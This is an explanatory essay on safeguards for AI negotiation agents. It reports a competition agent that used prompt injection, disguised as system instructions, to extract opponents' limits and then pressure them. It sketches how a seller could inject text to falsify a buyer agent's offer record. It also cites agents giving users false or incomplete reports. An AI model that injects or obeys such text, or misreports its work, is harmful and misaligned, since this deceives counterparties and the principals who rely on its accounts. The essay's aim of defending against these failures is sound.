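The clearest example of an attack designed for AI agents comes from a competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that then negotiated with one another about 120,000 times. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. A later version of the paper, published in PNAS, covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to GlobeNewswire (2026).

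The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, which means putting commands in text that a model should treat only as information. It disguised its messages as system instructions and got its opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make. It then pressured an opponent whenever that opponent proposed anything worse than that.

Using injection hurt the agent's ratings from opposing agents, which put it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction with the negotiation. The overall winner relied on thorough preparation and had safeguards to keep its plans from the other side. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and claimed more value than about 93% of the agents, so a company can do well without injection.

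The injection in the competition targeted private plans, but the same weakness could help an opponent falsify an offer record. If the buyer's agent works from a good record, the seller would gain more by changing that record than by hoping the agent forgets an offer. The seller can try to do this when a language model extracts offers from ordinary messages, because the seller writes text that the model reads. A misleading account of turn 9, or a passage that the model mistakes for an instruction, could lead it to change "delivery included" to "delivery extra".

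The false entry would then appear in every later prompt, just as an accidental extraction error would, so a record can make one successful lie more persistent than in a plain transcript. This follows from how such software works, but none of the studies above tested it.

The seller's messages must be able to add new offers to the record and withdraw old ones, but the buyer can prevent them from rewriting earlier entries. If the seller writes "we withdraw the $10,400 offer", the software changes the offer's status. If the seller writes "delivery was never included", the software stores this as a claim made at turn 30, next to the exact words from turn 9.

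It also helps if the extraction model reads one new message at a time and can fill in only the entry for that message, because an injected instruction could then falsify only that entry. However, if the seller mistypes a figure and honestly corrects it, the record will contain both versions, and the agent or a person will have to work out which one counts. The buyer should also keep the original messages, because the seller has no reason to accept a private record as proof in a dispute.

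### Checking each acceptance in software

Software can still prevent the loss when the agent tries to accept a deal. The simplest check compares the total with the $11,500 spending limit. The company sets that limit, so the seller can't change it by sending messages. This check would have protected the buyers who paid the trained seller more than their limits, and blocked the loss-making deals that Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept in *Who Should Know What?*. But it would let the invented overpayment through, because $11,200 is under the limit.

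Comparing a deal with the open offers can reveal a silent overpayment afterwards, but it can also prevent one if the software does it before the agent accepts. The check depends on an accurate record, so if the seller has managed to mark the $10,400 offer as withdrawn, the software will approve the worse deal.

Offers are also harder to compare when their terms differ. Software can't rank $10,400 due immediately against $10,600 due in sixty days unless the company has said what sixty days of credit is worth to it. The software can send such cases to a person, but that takes time, and the company will be tempted to switch off a check that stops too many good deals.

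*Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (Nakatsu and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence for checking conditions with code instead of a second model. Its agents, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to get a meeting with a simulated client that followed fixed rules. In five runs, the model had to write a message that met a list of conditions, such as asking a question and offering no discount. A fixed software check rejected all five messages, although a model reviewer had approved four of them.

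The comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the researchers hadn't told it about every condition. Their check was also stricter than the simulated client's own rules, so the client might have accepted some of the rejected messages. The experiment had only five runs and used conditions the researchers wrote themselves, so it can't show how often a model reviewer would overlook a better offer.

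In the study, a simpler check, which required every message to contain a question mark, rejected 11 messages, and the model fixed each one with a single extra request. Checking a price against a list should add similarly few requests, though an agent that wrongly believes it has the best price may need more than one retry.

Nakatsu and Wang also tested a way out of a deadlock. The simulated client demanded that the agent follow a link and sign a document, which the agent's rules forbade. Without help, the agent got the meeting in none of five runs. When software erased the agent's copy of the conversation and sent a fixed message, the agent got the meeting in all five. The researchers had written that message to satisfy the client's known rules, so it might not persuade a real client.

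A company that copied this procedure could cause a truncation loss. In the runs that always used the fixed message, the software cut the agent's history from 3,340–5,022 characters to 76, while the client kept its own memory. In the invented sale, the same reset would delete the turn-9 offer from the buyer's prompt, and a seller that could trigger the reset by creating a deadlock would benefit. To prevent this, the software should put the full offer record into the new prompt.

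### Numbering offers and confirming terms

The two sides can also make offers harder to confuse. If the seller labels its proposal "offer 4, $10,400 with delivery, valid until 30 June", the buyer can accept it by number, and software can check whether it has expired. The number makes it easy to check a false account of the offer against the original.

This works only if both sides use the numbers consistently. Expiry dates also let the seller apply pressure by setting short deadlines, and an agent that loses track of the date may miss a good offer or try to accept an expired one. Clear labels don't replace the checks on acceptance. In Bianchi and colleagues' games, agents put each proposed trade in a separate field, but Claude 2.1 still accepted one that it had no money to carry out.

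Confirming the terms before accepting helps an agent catch conditions it has overlooked. The agent lists the price, delivery, payment date and any other obligations, and asks the seller to agree that the list is complete. If the price depends on a service contract, the seller has to say so or put a false statement in writing.

A confirmation takes another message and gives the seller a chance to back out. It also doesn't prevent the overpayment, because the seller will confirm a price of $11,200. If the agent gets a term wrong, its message may count as a counter-offer and end the offer it was trying to accept. It is safer for software to write the list from the record than for the agent to write it from memory.

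### When a person should approve the deal

Nobody had to approve the deals in *Project Deal*, and Anthropic notes that it doesn't think companies should deploy agents this way. For a large purchase, human approval is cheap compared with what it can save. Suppose a review takes ten minutes of an employee's time and costs $10. If the agent misses an offer in 6% of purchases and each miss loses $800, missed offers cost an average of $48 per purchase, so the review pays for itself if the employee catches more than about 21% of them.

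The same review isn't worthwhile for an item at $12, the median price in *Project Deal*. Even if the buyer lost the whole $12 in 6% of purchases, the average loss per purchase would be 72 cents. A company would therefore review only deals above a certain size. But a seller that learns the threshold can keep each order just below it, so the company should also review a random sample of smaller deals.

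The employee needs the right information too. The users in Pan and colleagues' study had to rely on their agents' reports, some of which were false or incomplete. An employee who sees only "$11,200, delivery included in total, within budget" has no reason to object. The approval screen should use the offer record and show the best open offer beside the proposed deal.

A second model could review more deals than a person can. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using a moderator agent to detect and penalise a hostile party, but note that the hostile party might deceive the moderator too. A moderator, like a model grader, may also miss the same offer the agent missed.

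### Training agents to resist pressure

Companies can also train the buyer's agent. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a trained buyer against sellers that begged for a higher price, insulted the buyer or refused nearly every offer. Against the insulting seller, the trained buyer gained more than three times as much as the most capable untrained models. In one test, GPT-5.4 gained almost nothing even with high reasoning effort.

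This shows that training can help an agent hold out under pressure, which would make it harder to push from $10,400 to $11,200. It doesn't show that the agent would remember the $10,400, and an agent that ignores insults may still believe a polite, false summary of the talks.

Training for profit can make a buyer slightly more willing to believe what the seller tells it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a buyer this way, and it pushed prices down by about 45% of the available gain in the setting it had trained for. But its credulity score rose by 0.11 in negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, and the researchers saw the same effect in about ten separate training runs.
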